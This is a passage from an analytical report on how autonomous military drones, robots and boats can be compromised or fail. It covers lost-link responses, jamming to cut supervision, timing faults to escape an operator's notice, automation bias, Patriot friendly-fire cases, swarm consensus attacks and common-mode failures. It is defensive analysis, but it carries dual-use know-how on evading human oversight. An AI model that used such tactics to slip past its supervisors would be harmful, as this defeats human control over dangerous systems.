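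| Hold position | The chance of regaining contact | A vehicle that waits in a predictable place and uses up its fuel |
| Land or stop | People and traffic nearby | A nearly intact vehicle and the data on it |
| Continue | The mission | A vehicle that nobody can call off |
| Self-destruct | Secret data and technology | A destroyed vehicle for the price of jamming, and possibly casualties near it |

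The right choice depends mainly on what the owner most needs to protect. Continuing makes military sense for a cheap attack drone at the front, and a Molniya does this once the operator has locked it onto a target. Returning makes more sense for a surveillance aircraft full of secret equipment, but it works only if the aircraft can determine its position correctly, which the RQ-170 could not do if the disputed Iranian account is right.

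Self-destruction is the only behaviour in the table that reliably keeps a vehicle's data from a captor, but it is also the hardest to undo if the link failed for a harmless reason, such as a hill blocking the signal. It is a poor choice for a vehicle that flies over towns or works beside friendly troops.

Owners can combine these behaviours. An armed drone might return if it loses contact before an operator has approved a target, and continue if it loses contact afterwards. Owners must also decide how long the vehicle should wait before reacting. If it waits two seconds, brief interference can end a mission. If it waits five minutes, an aircraft flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than eight kilometres without supervision.

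Sabouri warns that a vehicle's standard response to losing its link may not suit its situation, as when a robot stops halfway up a staircase. An intruder could also alter the response before the mission. The vehicle would then behave normally while the link worked, so a test flight with good reception would not reveal the change.

### Provoking a handover

Sabouri's survey also raises the possibility that an attacker might remove the human from control by triggering a switch to autonomy. Some operators steer robots through virtual-reality headsets, and an attacker who makes the picture flicker or lag could cause nausea and disorientation. One proposed safety measure is software that detects when the operator is unwell and passes control to the robot. An attacker who knew about this feature could deliberately make the operator unwell to trigger it, then exploit the robot's less capable autonomous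 mode.

Sabouri therefore sets four requirements for such a handover. It should be gradual and proportional to the operator's impairment. It should also keep the robot stable, resist deliberate triggering, and let the operator take back control after recovering.

Sabouri identified this as a research problem, and no one has reported it as an attack. The detectors are also at an early stage. One scored 91.1% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but its users were sitting in a virtual-reality experiment, not steering a robot. Other researchers used doctored inputs to cut the accuracy of two kinds of detector by factors of 4.65 and 5.94. Most of the survey's evidence comes from drones, cars and other machines, and only about 15 of its roughly 130 sources tested four-legged robots directly.

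The reasoning applies to more vehicles than the evidence covers, because many already switch to autonomy when they lose their link. An attacker can trigger that switch with a jammer, without access to the operator's headset.

Jamming would be most useful to an intruder who had already corrupted the onboard software that takes over when the link is lost. In the truck example, the supervisor is the main safeguard against an attack based on the altered target list, and jamming the link prevents the supervisor from intervening. The corrupted software, which was meant to keep the system operating despite jamming, can then carry out the intruder's plan.

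A designer could reduce this danger by limiting what the vehicle can do when it is out of contact with its operators, for example by letting it navigate but not start an attack. However, jamming would then prevent attacks again.

### The stop command as an entry point

Some American and allied forces use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics, to guard perimeters and scout. In October 2025 Spain's INCIBE-CERT, a cybersecurity response team, disclosed several flaws in the robot. According to Sabouri, its control channel reportedly had no encryption and did not check who was sending commands, so an attacker on the same network could impersonate the operator's tablet and take over the robot through the same channel a guard would use to stop it.

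The central dilemma of remote override is that a stop command is both a safeguard and an entry point for attackers, because it lets someone outside the vehicle change what it does. Removing the command closes that entry point but also takes away the operator's control. Scharre objects to cutting the link because doing so makes an intrusion somewhat less likely but far more damaging, and the same objection applies here.

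One compromise is to keep a channel that can carry only a stop command. Someone who forged the command could halt the vehicle but could not steer it or choose a target. This seems a good tradeoff for a single armed drone, since losing a mission to a false stop is less serious than the deaths that may follow if operators cannot stop it. It looks worse for a whole fleet in the middle of a battle, where one forged message might ground every vehicle at once. If "stop" means "land", the enemy may also be able to capture them.

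The designer also has to decide what the vehicle does when it receives no signal. A jammer can stop a vehicle that needs a regular signal to keep going, or block the stop command to one that keeps going until it receives one. Encryption can protect against forged commands, but it can't get a blocked command through.

A person beside a weapon can switch it off by hand, without relying on a communications link. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons exempted certain supervised defensive weapons from special approval only if they were in the same place as people who could shut them down manually after a malfunction. The 2023 version drops that condition, so the armed forces can, for example, put such a weapon on an uncrewed vessel to defend it without that approval. The weapon's supervisor may then be able to override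 it only through the link.

Under the same directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its time and area limits must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the weapon can only end the engagement.

### One operator and twenty vehicles

Even with a perfect link, an operator can't respond to a fault they haven't seen. If one operator supervises 20 vehicles and spends 30 seconds on each in turn, they return to each vehicle every 10 minutes (20 × 30 = 600 seconds). A fault that begins at a random moment can therefore go unnoticed for up to 10 minutes, and for about 5 minutes on average. Scaleout's test drone needed only about 5 minutes for its whole mission.

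This assumes that the operator recognises the fault at the first look. If T is the length of a round and p is the chance of recognising the fault at each look, then:

average wait = T/2 + T × (1/p − 1)

If an operator looks at each vehicle once every 10 minutes and has an even chance of noticing a problem at each look, the average wait is 15 minutes, made up of 5 minutes until the first look and 10 more because of missed looks. If the chance is one in four, the average wait is 35 minutes. This wait is the "time to notice" in the earlier formula for damage, and it grows in direct proportion to the number of vehicles each operator supervises.

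An intruder can time a fault to begin just after the operator has moved on to the next vehicle, giving it almost 10 minutes to run before the operator returns. Alarms can shorten this time considerably, because the operator can go straight to the vehicle that reports a problem. But a corrupted vehicle may not report one, and an intruder could set off a false alarm on another vehicle as a distraction.

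The value of p probably also falls during a long, quiet shift. Hawley, a psychologist who worked with the US Army's air defence systems for more than 35 years, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people who only monitor a machine are slower to notice a problem and then slower to take control. They may also lose the skill of operating it by hand. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

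### Automation bias

An operator who is watching the right vehicle at the right moment may still trust the software when it is wrong. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, or delegate too much thinking to it, even when the evidence contradicts the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences, and concluded that this bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious mistakes. We cannot tell from incidents how common the problem is, because nobody investigates the cases in which an operator correctly overruled the machine.

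An experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, gives a better idea of how readily people defer. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more pictures. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some or all of the aircraft's identifying features were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The source of the recommendation and whether it was correct were both random.

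People who received a recommendation changed their answer 23% of the time. Many already agreed with the advice, so this figure understates how often people gave way when they disagreed. If the advice was random and right half the time, it must have contradicted about half of their answers, so they probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements.

Some participants were told that the AI had gone through "extensive testing and training", and others that it was still in testing. The more favorable description raised the rate at which participants changed their answers by only about 1.7 percentage points, while harder pictures raised it by about 3.5. A warning that a drone's software may be unreliable might therefore do little to stop an operator from accepting a corrupted label, especially when the picture is poor. Participants with a moderate background in AI relied on the system most.

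These results measure reliance more than bias. The main measure counted changes from wrong answers to right ones the same as changes from right to wrong. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. They also deferred to human analysts, most of all to one with extensive training. The researchers argued that ordinary adults were a fair test because the task needed no special expertise. But a trained operator who knows what a friendly truck looks like should have better grounds for rejecting advice.

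### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, with no intruder involved. Each crew was at the controls and had some power to prevent the attack.

The crew that shot down the British Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, dates this to the early hours of 23 March local time, a day earlier than Scharre's account. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

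The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the full picture of the surrounding airspace. The inquiry thought that this picture would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose identification signal had failed. The Tornado's crew did not know that their signal had failed, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for such a failure. An enemy could isolate a battery's crew in a similar way by jamming its links.

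The loss of the American F/A-18 involved a different step in the override. Hawley gives the battalion officer's order as "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant this only as preparation, but a launcher fired automatically after leaving standby. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18.

The system received the command and executed it promptly, but the command did something other than what its sender intended. Operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight.

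The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. These nine engagements and the two involving aircraft make up the eleven mentioned earlier. *Machine Failing* counts twelve because it includes an incident in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft. By that count, three of the twelve engagements (25%) were friendly fire.

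The Board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. If, hypothetically, the software had misidentified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. A system can therefore classify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong about many of the targets it recommends shooting.

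Investigators disagreed about what was mainly at fault. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and said they had followed the rules (American Forces Press Service, 2004). Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Vane was concerned about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley, whom the Army asked to investigate, thought the crews had done what they were trained to do, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

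*Machine Failing* reports that the weakness in identifying friendly aircraft had appeared in training exercises before the shootdowns, and that pilots were afraid to fly near Patriots. But the contractor had left testing with users until the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design. On this account, Scharre's explanation of the shootdowns as "normal" accidents fits the false missile track, which was hard to foresee, better than the known identification failures. The Board itself was puzzled that nobody had fixed those failures.

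The evidence supports Hawley and *Machine Failing* more than it supports blaming the individual operators. Telling the crew to be more vigilant would not have given them the picture of the airspace they lacked or changed what "ready" did.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the order effectively disabled the batteries. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later added more checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

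## How does one compromised vehicle affect a swarm?

Suppose the army sends twenty of the small armed aircraft from the earlier example to search for the radar vehicle together. They form a swarm, a group of vehicles that coordinate with one another instead of each having its own pilot. An intruder who has compromised one aircraft may be able to influence the other nineteen as well, because all twenty exchange positions, headings and sightings and act on what they receive.

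Trouble can affect the whole swarm in three ways:

- The compromised aircraft sends false information and the others act on it. Their own software is intact and works as its designers intended.
- The compromised aircraft passes malicious code to the others, which then become compromised too.
- All the aircraft share a flaw, or depend on the same signal, and fail together. This is a common-mode failure. Nothing passes from one aircraft to another, although an observer might think that something had.

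Supporters of swarms often call them robust because no member is essential. Winfield and Nembrini, in *Safety in Numbers*, observed that researchers asserted this robustness much more often than they backed it up with experiments or analysis. The claim is also mainly about losing a member, which is a different problem from having a compromised member stay in the swarm.

### One false report among five

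A Byzantine fault occurs when a member of a group gives false or inconsistent information, either because it has malfunctioned or because an attacker controls it. The term covers both a broken compass and a hacked computer because the other members may be unable to tell the two apart.

Suppose five drones choose a common heading by averaging their reports. Four report a heading of 10 degrees and the fifth, which is compromised, reports 100. The average is (4 × 10 + 100) / 5 = 28 degrees. If the drones discard the highest and lowest reports before averaging, three reports of 10 remain and the average is 10 degrees.

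An error of 18 degrees is only the start, because swarms usually repeat the exchange many times. In each round, every honest drone replaces its heading with the average of all five. If the compromised drone reports 100 every time, the honest drones move to 28, then to (4 × 28 + 100) / 5 = 42.4, then to about 54. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after t rounds their heading is:

100 − 90 × 0.8<sup>t</sup>

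That is about 90 degrees after ten rounds and 99 after twenty. The honest drones keep adjusting to the compromised one, which never adjusts to them. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier proofs that one member can bring a whole averaging network to any value by holding its own value there.

### Trimmed averaging

LeBlanc and colleagues studied a method called W-MSR, which trims extreme values before averaging. Each member has neighbours, meaning the members whose messages it receives directly, and assumes that at most F of them are compromised. In each round it does the following:

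1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. It discards the F largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

In symbols, member i updates its value x<sub>i</sub> like this:

x<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = Σ w<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>(t)

The sum covers member i itself and the neighbours whose values it kept. The weights w<sub>ij</sub> are positive and add up to one.

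With F = 1, an honest drone in the example receives 10, 10, 10 and 100. It discards the 100, has no value below 10 to discard, and stays on course. This requires no information about which neighbour is compromised or how the rest of the swarm is connected.

If no honest member has more than F compromised neighbours, the honest members' values stay within their initial range. Any value above that range must come from a compromised neighbour. An honest member has at most F of these, so it removes all such values when it discards the F largest. Discarding the F smallest likewise removes any value below the range.

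Trimmed averaging still lets a compromised member choose a value within the honest members' starting range. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 members in which the best-connected one was compromised. With plain averaging, it pulled the others outside their starting range of 0 to 1. With trimmed averaging, they agreed on a value within that range, but the compromised member could decide which one. This does little harm if the honest drones already agree closely on a heading. If half of them favour one valley and half another, the compromised drone may be able to choose which valley they all take, or send them all into the ridge between.

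Trimming also discards honest reports. For example, a drone that is the only one to detect a real change in the wind looks just like a compromised one.

### Enough links in the right places

Discarding values can stop a swarm from agreeing. In one of LeBlanc's examples, eight members form two groups of four. Each member receives messages from everyone in its own group and from two members of the other, and F is 2. If one group starts with a heading of 10 and the other with 50, every member discards the two values from the other group as extremes, so no member ever changes course. This happens with no compromised members, in a network that looks well connected because an enemy would have to remove five members to cut it in two.

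LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter measure, network robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of members that do not overlap, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If V<sub>i</sub> is the set of member i's neighbours, then for every pair of non-empty, disjoint sets S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub>, at least one set S<sub>k</sub> must contain a member i for which:

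|V<sub>i</sub> \ S<sub>k</sub>| ≥ r

The left-hand side counts the neighbours of i that are outside its set.

If each honest member may have up to F compromised neighbours, a (2F + 1)-robust network is enough to guarantee agreement. In such a network, either the group of honest members with the highest values or the group with the lowest contains a member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. At most F of those neighbours are compromised, so at least F + 1 are honest. The member discards at most F of the honest neighbours' values, so it uses at least one, which moves its own value towards those outside the group. A network that is only 2F-robust can fail to reach agreement.

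If at most F members of the whole swarm are compromised and each sends the same value to everyone, the network must instead be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two groups with no members in common, either every member of one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least F + 1 members of the two groups combined have that many neighbours outside their own group. A radio broadcast normally gives everyone the same value. Over separate links, a compromised drone could report 10 to half the swarm and 50 to the other half, and the honest members would then need to form an (F + 1)-robust network by themselves.

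All of this takes more links than plain averaging, which needs only enough to connect the swarm. The table applies the (2F + 1) condition to 20 drones with two-way links.

| Compromised neighbours each drone can tolerate (F) | Robustness needed | Fewest neighbours per drone | Links: bare minimum | Links: known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 55 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 91 |
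| 3 | 7 | 7 | 70 | 127 |

From F = 1 onwards, the minimum number of links is calculated by counting neighbours, and a network with so few links may not be robust enough. The last column uses a method from the same paper, which starts with a small, fully connected group and links each additional drone to 2F + 1 existing ones. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) looks for the networks with the greatest robustness and the fewest links. Even if all 20 drones can hear one another, which takes 190 links, the condition covers at most four compromised neighbours.

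Every extra link also adds radio traffic, which an enemy can jam or use to find the drones. This is a problem for designers who moved decisions on board to avoid depending on radio.

Other methods can work with fewer links, but they generally require each member to know how the whole network is connected, which *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) calls unrealistic in large networks. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stricter condition on links as the trade-off for a method that is practical to compute.

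Drones also move, so the links between them form and break. When LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links at random in nine out of every ten rounds of their simulation, the members still agreed, but more slowly. Their proof requires the network to regain its full robustness at regular intervals, which a swarm scattered by hills or jamming may not do. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) addresses this by controlling the robots' movement to preserve the links they need. A swarm cannot easily check its own robustness in flight, because the problem is coNP-complete, according to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022). No known method can check every large network efficiently, so designers prefer layouts they already know to be robust.

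### When one drone's position endangers another

Trimmed averaging works for a quantity that all members should agree on, such as a heading. It is much less useful for positions, because every drone should report a different one, so there is no majority to compare a report with.

*SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) used simulations to test whether spoofing one drone's satellite navigation could make another drone crash. The spoofed drone reports a false position, and its neighbours move to keep the formation together. If the software gives too much weight to keeping formation, this can override a neighbour's attempt to avoid an obstacle. Encrypting the messages does not help, because the false position comes from a genuine member of the swarm. Investigators might also miss the attack by examining the drone that crashed, which had received correct satellite signals.

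The researchers ran 100 missions in each of six set-ups, with swarms of 5, 10 or 15 drones. No drone crashed without interference. When interference was added, their search software found a way to cause a crash in 21% to 74% of missions, depending on the set-up, and in 48.8% on average. Larger swarms were more vulnerable, but in these tests they were also denser and passed closer to the obstacle, so crowding may have mattered more than the number of drones.

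The simulation results are useful to a designer who wants to know whether a weakness exists, but these percentages are not an attacker's chances of success. The search software could replay the same mission until something worked, and the simulated attacker knew the swarm's route and control software. A real attacker would probably also have less control over the spoofed drone, as the White Sands test suggests.

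A test that finds no weaknesses in a swarm may be misleading. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, report that an earlier tool found no weaknesses in a second swarm-control algorithm. A new tool then found them in both algorithms, with average success rates of 60.2% and 86.5%. The second algorithm had already been vulnerable, but the first tool had searched for the weakness in the wrong way. This work took place entirely in simulation.

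One remedy is for drones to check their neighbours' positions with another sensor, such as a camera. In 2023, Yao and colleagues knew of no mainstream distributed drone swarm that used this or any similar protection. *Geocaching inspired resilient path planning for drone swarms* describes a simulated alternative in which drones plan their route together. The working drones can follow the route as long as fewer than (n − d) / 2 drones are faulty, where n is the number of drones and d is the number of dimensions in which they move. In a swarm of 20 drones moving in three dimensions, up to eight can be faulty.

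### A half-broken robot is worse than a dead one

A vehicle can also mislead its neighbours without sending a false number. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested this with ten small wheeled laboratory robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot kept a short distance from the others but turned back towards the group if it drifted away. No single robot could tell where the beacon was. The group moved towards it only because the robots reacted to one another, and it needed at least five robots to do so.

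The researchers made some robots fail completely, which turned them into obstacles. In others, only the motors failed, so the robots stood still but kept flashing the infrared signal that marked them as group members. The table shows how long the rest of the group took to get clear, averaged over ten runs per case. The baseline is the time the group would have taken if the failure had not slowed it.

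| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 seconds |
| One robot, complete | 387 seconds |
| Two robots, complete | 453 seconds |
| One robot, motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 seconds, but in four of ten runs the group never reached the beacon |

The other robots easily went around a robot that had failed completely. A robot whose motors had failed but which still signalled held the others back, and sometimes healthy robots stayed behind with it. The times varied considerably between runs, but the difference between one complete failure and one motor failure is unlikely to be due to chance.

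Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated how larger groups would cope with failures. A larger group moves more slowly and has further to go to get clear of a failed robot, so its recovery time grows in proportion to its size, at about 88 seconds per robot. More robots also means more failures in that time. If each robot averages eight hours between failures, their model gives a group of 40 only about a 50% chance of continuing to work. The group would need almost an hour to get clear, during which four or five robots would fail on average, and the model assumes that it can survive four. With 24 hours between failures, a group of 70 would be 90% reliable, the same as a group of 20 with eight hours between failures.

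The model depends on any group being able to cope with a tenth of its robots failing, an assumption drawn from experiments with ten robots. It also describes one unusual way of moving, and a drone with its own map and destination would probably not hover beside a stranded neighbour. Still, an intruder who wanted to delay a closely knit swarm might do more harm by partly disabling a vehicle than by destroying it.

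Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that robots need a way to detect and deal with failing neighbours. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) presents a method meant to resolve gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. The method worked as well as or better than reacting to faults in almost all the cases tested. It is better suited to a motor that is wearing out than to an intrusion, which may give no warning.

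### Robots that exclude liars

Trimmed averaging limits a compromised member's influence in each round but never removes that member from the group. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tried to make dishonesty expensive enough that compromised robots would eventually lose their influence.

Researchers gave 24 small wheeled robots the task of estimating what share of a black and white tiled floor was white. The correct answer was 25%. A robot had to spend digital tokens to submit an estimate. It earned a reward if the estimate was reasonably close to the others, but got nothing back if the system rejected the estimate as an outlier. All robots also received a basic allowance at longer and longer intervals. The robots kept the accounts themselves on a blockchain, a shared record that changes only when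 a majority of approved members agree, so there was no central computer that could fail or be taken over by an intruder.

Up to nine of the 24 robots always reported that there were no white tiles. With nine such robots, a plain average of the estimates would be about 15.6%, off by more than nine percentage points. With tokens, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points because the dishonest robots ran out of tokens and could no longer submit estimates. Agreement took longer when there were more dishonest robots because the system rejected more estimates.

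The researchers repeated each test five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation, and got similar results. This makes it easier to trust their tests with up to 120 robots, which they ran only in simulation. They also simulated dishonest robots that gave random answers, and the outcome was much the same.

The dishonest robots in these experiments reported either zero or a random number. A skilled intruder could instead report estimates only slightly below the honest ones, earn tokens for them and shift the result a little. The method also takes time, which is a bigger problem for an attack drone that flies for a few minutes than for robots studying a floor. And a drone still has its warhead after losing its tokens, even though it may no longer be able to influence the others' estimate.

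### Malicious code passed between vehicles

Unlike a false heading, malicious code changes the software of the drone that receives it, and that drone may then pass the code on. The code can spread if the vehicles are designed to send one another software, AI models or other files in flight and do not check them properly. It can also spread if a flaw in the program that reads incoming messages lets a specially made message run as code.

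How much harm one compromised vehicle can do to a swarm depends heavily on how the vehicles communicate. Drones that coordinate by recognising markings on one another's wings, as V2Us may do, give an intruder little opportunity to send code, although a false marking might confuse them. A radio link that carries only positions and headings is harder to misuse than a general network connection.

If malicious code does spread, it undermines the defences against false reports. Trimmed averaging depends on each drone having no more than F compromised neighbours. Suppose the five drones have set F at 1 and the compromised one infects a second, which also starts reporting 100. Each honest drone now receives 10, 10, 100 and 100. It discards one of the 100s, averages the rest with its own heading of 10, and gets 32.5. In later rounds its heading moves further towards 100.

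The extra links that protect a swarm from false reports could also help malicious code spread. If 20 drones are linked in a chain and each can infect only its neighbours in one round, code that starts at one end needs 19 rounds to reach the other, but it may need only one round if every drone is linked to every other. A designer can avoid much of this conflict by limiting the extra links to short reports in a fixed format, so that drones have more reports to compare but no new ways to exchange files.

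For an infection to spread from drone to drone, each new drone must also have a flaw that the code can exploit, which is likely in a swarm of identical vehicles.

### Common-mode failure

An intruder who can exploit a shared flaw directly does not need one drone to infect the next. Suppose an army has 100 drones, each with an independent 1% chance of being compromised. On average one will be compromised, and it is virtually impossible that all of them will be. If there is instead a 1% chance that an intruder finds a flaw all 100 share and uses it against all of them, the average is still one, but the army has a 1% chance of losing every drone.

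| | Independent chance of 1% each | One shared flaw with a chance of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than five | About 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 10<sup>−200</sup> | 1% |

The figure of 10<sup>−200</sup> is 0.01 multiplied by itself 100 times. It is so small that any realistic chance of a shared flaw matters more. Even a chance of one in 10,000 would account for practically all the risk of losing the whole swarm.

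Buying more drones does not reduce the risk from a shared flaw. With 1,000 drones instead of 100, the chance of losing all of them independently falls to 10<sup>−2000</sup>, but the chance of losing them all to the shared flaw is still 1%. An army that looked only at average losses would not see the difference. Neither would one that had flown the swarm 50 times without trouble, because a swarm with a 1% chance of failure per flight has about a 60% chance of completing 50 flights without incident.

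A swarm's shared weakness can also lie outside its software. Yao and colleagues mention a drone show in Hong Kong where 46 drones crashed because satellite navigation was jammed. The drones all relied on the same signals, so the failure did not have to spread from one drone to another.

Software makes such dependence more likely because it is easy to copy. An article in EX2 on the American defence company Anduril presents this as an advantage, since a software change can reach every system in service quickly and almost simultaneously. That is useful when the change repairs a flaw, but a faulty or malicious change could spread just as quickly, as one might have from Russia's "1001" firmware servers.

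Comparing reports doesn't help if most of the swarm has the same fault. If three of five drones wrongly report 100 and two correctly report 10, discarding the highest and lowest leaves 10, 100 and 100, which average 70. The token system could do worse, because it would treat the correct reports as outliers and stop giving tokens to the drones that sent them. Giving vehicles different software would make a shared fault less likely, but it would also make the vehicles harder to maintain.

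An intruder can also look for whatever the vehicles have in common, so the table's independent column describes accidents and enemy gunfire better than it describes a planned intrusion.

### The US Navy's drone boats

Three malfunctions during American tests in 2025 show how real groups of autonomous vessels can fail. None of the reports mentions an attack.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when some of them rejected their inputs and automatically went into idle. They drifted in the way of other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at nine the next morning. The boats used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The main account is The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025). The extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* shows that 30 was the number of boats in the launch, and The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling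 Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen stopped.

Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril acknowledged frequent failures in a blog post responding to the Journal's reporting.

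The other two incidents come from Jeans, a Reuters journalist, who reported in August on tests of boats made by two American companies, Saronic and BlackSea. During a July test off California, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat struck the stalled boat's side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) says the second boat approached at high speed and apparently continued on its course afterwards.

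A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain went into the water but was rescued and declined medical care.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both incidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. Jeans does not report that this software caused either incident, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

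The May incident looks most like a common-mode failure, because more than a dozen boats stopped in the same exercise and the sailors blamed a software configuration. This is an inference, since the public accounts don't say whether the boats failed at the same moment or exactly what they had in common. The designers may have considered it safe for a boat to idle when it receives a command it can't use. Idling is reasonable for one boat in open water, but much less so for a dozen boats among other ships.

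In the July collision, one boat stopped and another failed to avoid it. Nothing in the reports indicates that the first sent the second a false message, or that the two were coordinating at all. Bjerknes and Winfield's laboratory robots coped well with a neighbour that had failed completely, but they moved very slowly and could sense it at close range, whereas a fast boat in waves has less time to react.

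### Is a swarm robust because no member is essential?

The claim holds for a swarm that loses members completely and one at a time. In Bjerknes and Winfield's study, the complete failure of two robots out of ten delayed the swarm by about two minutes. Shooting down two drones out of twenty would probably not stop an attack, and the swarm has no leader whose loss would stop it.

How much further the claim extends depends on how the members work together. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish between parallel work, in which any robot could do the job alone and more robots finish it sooner, and teamwork, in which the result depends on the robots' interaction. If twenty drones each search their own strip of ground, they are doing parallel work, and an intruder who compromises one can spoil one strip. If they hold a formation by reacting to one another's positions, they are doing teamwork, and one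 compromised drone may affect them all.

Many military swarms would combine parallel work with teamwork, as drones running Swarmer's software do. The drones attack in parallel but coordinate to decide which one makes each attack. If a drone crashes, another can take over its task. But if a compromised drone falsely reports a successful attack, the target could be left untouched because the others would have no reason to take over. Averaging the drones' reports would not reveal this, since only one drone has anything to report, so another drone would have to check the target.

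None of these studies tested a real military swarm under attack. The tests with real robots used at most 24 slow machines on a laboratory floor, the drone experiments were simulations, and the Navy's boats were not attacked. DARPA's SABER programme will not fill this gap because it largely leaves out swarms. It would be unwise to apply the percentages from any of these studies to a fleet at sea or in the air.

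The army with twenty aircraft therefore needs to know how many it can lose and how many can send false reports before the rest go wrong. It also needs to know what all twenty have in common, which an enemy can learn from a single captured aircraft.

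## Which technical designs contain an intrusion?

If an intruder gets into one component of the small armed aircraft from the earlier example, such as its AI model or camera software, good design can still limit what the intruder does next. Every design below leaves some weaknesses, and most require extra weight, power, money or time, which are limited in cheap drones.

| Design | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main costs |
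|---|---|---|---|
| Separate compartments | Malicious code spreading from the AI or camera to flight control or the weapon | False information sent through permitted channels | Redesigned software and a suitable processor |
| Signed software and secure start-up | Unauthorised changes to software and files | Stolen signing keys, and flaws in genuine software | Key management, and slower changes in the field |
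| Erasure on capture | A captor reading keys and models | A crash that disables the erasure, and false triggers | Tamper sensors, backup power and lost evidence |
| Comparison of sensors | Sudden or crude spoofing | Slow deception, or deception of every sensor at once | Extra sensors, weight and power |
| Run-time assurance | Breaches of set limits, such as an area boundary | A wrong target inside the limits | Unused space near the boundary, and some interrupted missions |
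| Varied software | One flaw disabling the whole fleet | Flaws in parts that all versions share | More testing and maintenance |
| Onboard cyber defence | Some attacks while the vehicle is out of contact | Attacks it fails to detect, and harmful responses | Computing power and training |

### Separating navigation, AI and weapon release

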